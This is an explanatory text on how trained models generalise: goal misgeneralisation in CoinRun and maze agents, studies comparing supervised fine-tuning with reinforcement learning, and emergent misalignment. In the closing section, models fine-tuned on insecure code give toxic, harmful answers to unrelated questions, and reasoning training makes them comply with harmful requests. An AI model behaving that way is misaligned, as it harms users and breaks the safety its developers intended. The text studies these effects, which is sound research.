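### The agent that ran past the coin

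In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced the second kind of failure in CoinRun. They trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin in its usual place at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent gets a low reward in a new setting because it competently pursues a different goal. The cleaning robot in the previous section, by contrast, had the right goal but misjudged the situation.

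The success rate alone can hide this failure, because an agent running to the right will often hit a coin that lies in its path. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard trained agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The paper suggests that the difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

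It can also be hard to tell which goal an agent has learned. Moving right and moving towards the end wall look the same in an ordinary level, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and adding a coin did not noticeably change them. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different substitutes for the intended goal.

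Three other experiments varied the cause:

- Agents trained in mazes with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent earned a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

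Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test to distinguish lost skill from a wrong goal. It compares the probability of the agent's path if the agent is heading for some goal with its probability under a fixed rule that reacts only to what is directly ahead. On paths constructed for a simple grid, the test put the probability of goal-directed behaviour above 99.9% for a direct route to the wrong place and at about 7% for a path that mostly wandered. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. The test also describes only behaviour, so it doesn't establish that the network contains a representation of a goal.

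### Is this overfitting?

The CoinRun agent has not overfit, because running to the right earns the full reward on every level in the training distribution. Cobbe and colleagues found almost no gap between training and test performance with 16,000 training levels and the deeper network, and Langosco and colleagues used a similar network and six times as many levels. Testing on held-out levels can't reveal the problem, because the coin is at the end of those levels too.

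Moving right works as a shortcut because the coin is always at the right end of the training levels. Training on more levels of the same kind doesn't help, but a small change in the distribution can. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

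It is surprising that 2% was enough, since networks trained on Waterbirds often memorised the exceptions and kept the shortcut. One likely reason is that 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000 exceptions, many more than the 56 waterbirds on land. But a little variety wasn't enough in the maze game, where agents kept using the cheese's usual location until its placement varied over quite a large region.

### Does supervised fine-tuning memorise?

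Developers fine-tune language models in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and receives a reward for good ones. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared how well training by each method carries over to changed tasks.

One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt included the new rule. The other task was to follow a route through a city. The model trained with compass directions such as "north" and was tested with relative ones such as "left". Each task had a text-only version and a version with images. The researchers also changed only the images, switching from black cards to red ones or from New York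 to other cities.

Both methods started from the same version of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which had already undergone some supervised fine-tuning, and used the same amount of computation. The table shows their percentage scores on the changed tasks.

| Change | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
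| Directions, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Directions, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card colour | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| City | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

(The scores for changed directions count correct steps, not completed routes.)

Reinforcement learning did better in every row, though its gain on the changed card values was only 3 to 4 points. It also needed supervised fine-tuning first, because without it the model's answers were too disorganised to earn rewards and every run failed. Reinforcement learning couldn't restore performance on the changed rules after too much supervised fine-tuning.

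The word "memorizes" in the title is stronger than these results support. A model that still counts a jack as 10 may have learned a general method for the game but be applying the old rule. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They told the model to use new names for the moves but scored its answers by the old names. The table gives their Sokoban results for a Qwen model, in per cent. The harder puzzles have a larger grid and two boxes.

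| Training | Original task | Moves renamed as numbers | Same prompt, scored by old names | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 93 | 19 |
| Answers, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 0 | 9 |
| Worked reasoning | 100 | 80 | 3 | 28 |
| Worked reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 0 | 40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 69 | 0 | 10 |

The model in the first row kept its skill but ignored the new instruction, as the CoinRun agent ignored the coin. The instructions had never varied in training, so the model could get every answer right without using them. Varying the names of the moves fixed this, but the model also needed examples with worked reasoning to do better on harder puzzles.

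Lin and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning, but their evidence is stronger on what causes the failure than on which method is better. They tested only two tasks and two base models. In Sokoban, reinforcement learning brought one of the models, Llama, to only 43% on the original task, so that result was a weak baseline. The worked reasoning used for supervised fine-tuning also came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning on each task.

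### Later challenges

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that some comparisons had stopped supervised training too early. They fine-tuned base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, the largest Qwen model was better at mathematics but had gained little elsewhere and was worse at following instructions. On many tests outside mathematics, performance fell at first, then rose above its starting point. After eight passes, the model's score on graduate-level science questions had risen from 44.1% to 63.3%.

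Repeating examples helped. With the same batch size and number of training steps, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave a science score of 59.9%, against 46.8% for one pass over 20,000. Clear overfitting appeared only when training ran for 16 passes at a high learning rate that never decreased. The benefits also depended on good solutions in the training data and a capable base model. Weaker models produced longer answers but improved little, which suggests they copied the style of the reasoning and not its method.

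Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning usually receive different amounts of data. In their set-up, reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each mathematics problem, while supervised fine-tuning used one correct solution. Reinforcement learning raised a Qwen model's average score on reasoning tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning did about as well when it used the same total number of attempts, roughly 138,000, including wrong ones. It did better still when 10% of the attempts came from a larger model.

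But the other 90% came from the model already trained with reinforcement learning. Supervised training can therefore pass on what a model learned through reinforcement learning, so the training objective alone doesn't explain the difference. Developers may still have needed the reinforcement learning to get that data. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning has an advantage in models that handle images and text, but it too looks for the cause in the training data and tries to close the gap by filtering them.

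Another explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model less, because the model learns from its own answers. Lin and colleagues tested part of this by adding a penalty to supervised fine-tuning for moving far from the original model. The penalty helped with changed instructions, but varied prompts helped more. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that studies also disagree about combining the methods. Some find that supervised fine-tuning prepares a model for reinforcement learning, while others find that it does harm when the base model is already strong. The slogan therefore summarises Chu and colleagues' experiments fairly, but it is not a general law about the two methods.

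### When narrow training spreads too widely

Models can also generalize too broadly from fine-tuning, unlike in the earlier cases, where what they learned was too closely tied to their training conditions. Betley and colleagues found this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned language models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

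Two control conditions narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, so training on code is not enough. Neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational material, so flawed code is not enough either. The effect seems to depend on what the example implies about whoever is answering, since supplying flawed code for a lesson is helpful but supplying it to someone who expects working code is not.

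*Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training. Given the two controls, not all further training can cause this erosion. Another explanation may be that a general trait is easier to learn than a narrow one. A model trained on much of the internet already represents harmful behaviour in general, whereas to be "harmful in code, helpful everywhere else" it must also learn an exception.

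The compression account of shortcuts makes this more precise. Suppose, with invented figures, that the general change takes 100 bits to describe and the narrow one 150, and that both predict the insecure code equally well. The general change then gives the shorter total description, however many examples of insecure code there are. If the training data also include ordinary answers to other questions, and the general change needs 5 extra bits for each, the narrow change gives the shorter total once there are more than ten such answers. This account fits the educational control, where the examples don't call for a harmful trait. But the controls don't test it directly. A direct test would train a model to learn only the narrow behaviour and measure whether this takes more data or a larger change to the weights.

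Emergent misalignment is almost the opposite of overfitting, because what these models learned carried over to questions far from their training data. Detecting it requires questions on subjects other than coding, because insecure code counts as correct on a held-out set of coding tasks with insecure answers.

The same kind of spread can be useful. Ren and colleagues trained a model on worked solutions to Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, and its score on the science questions rose from 44.1% to 53.0%. They suggest it had learned general habits such as checking its work and going back after a mistake. But their mathematics training also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the answer would serve "educational purposes". Compliance rose much more when the training solutions included the long reasoning than when they contained only the final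 explanation, so the habits that helped with science may also have weakened the models' refusals.
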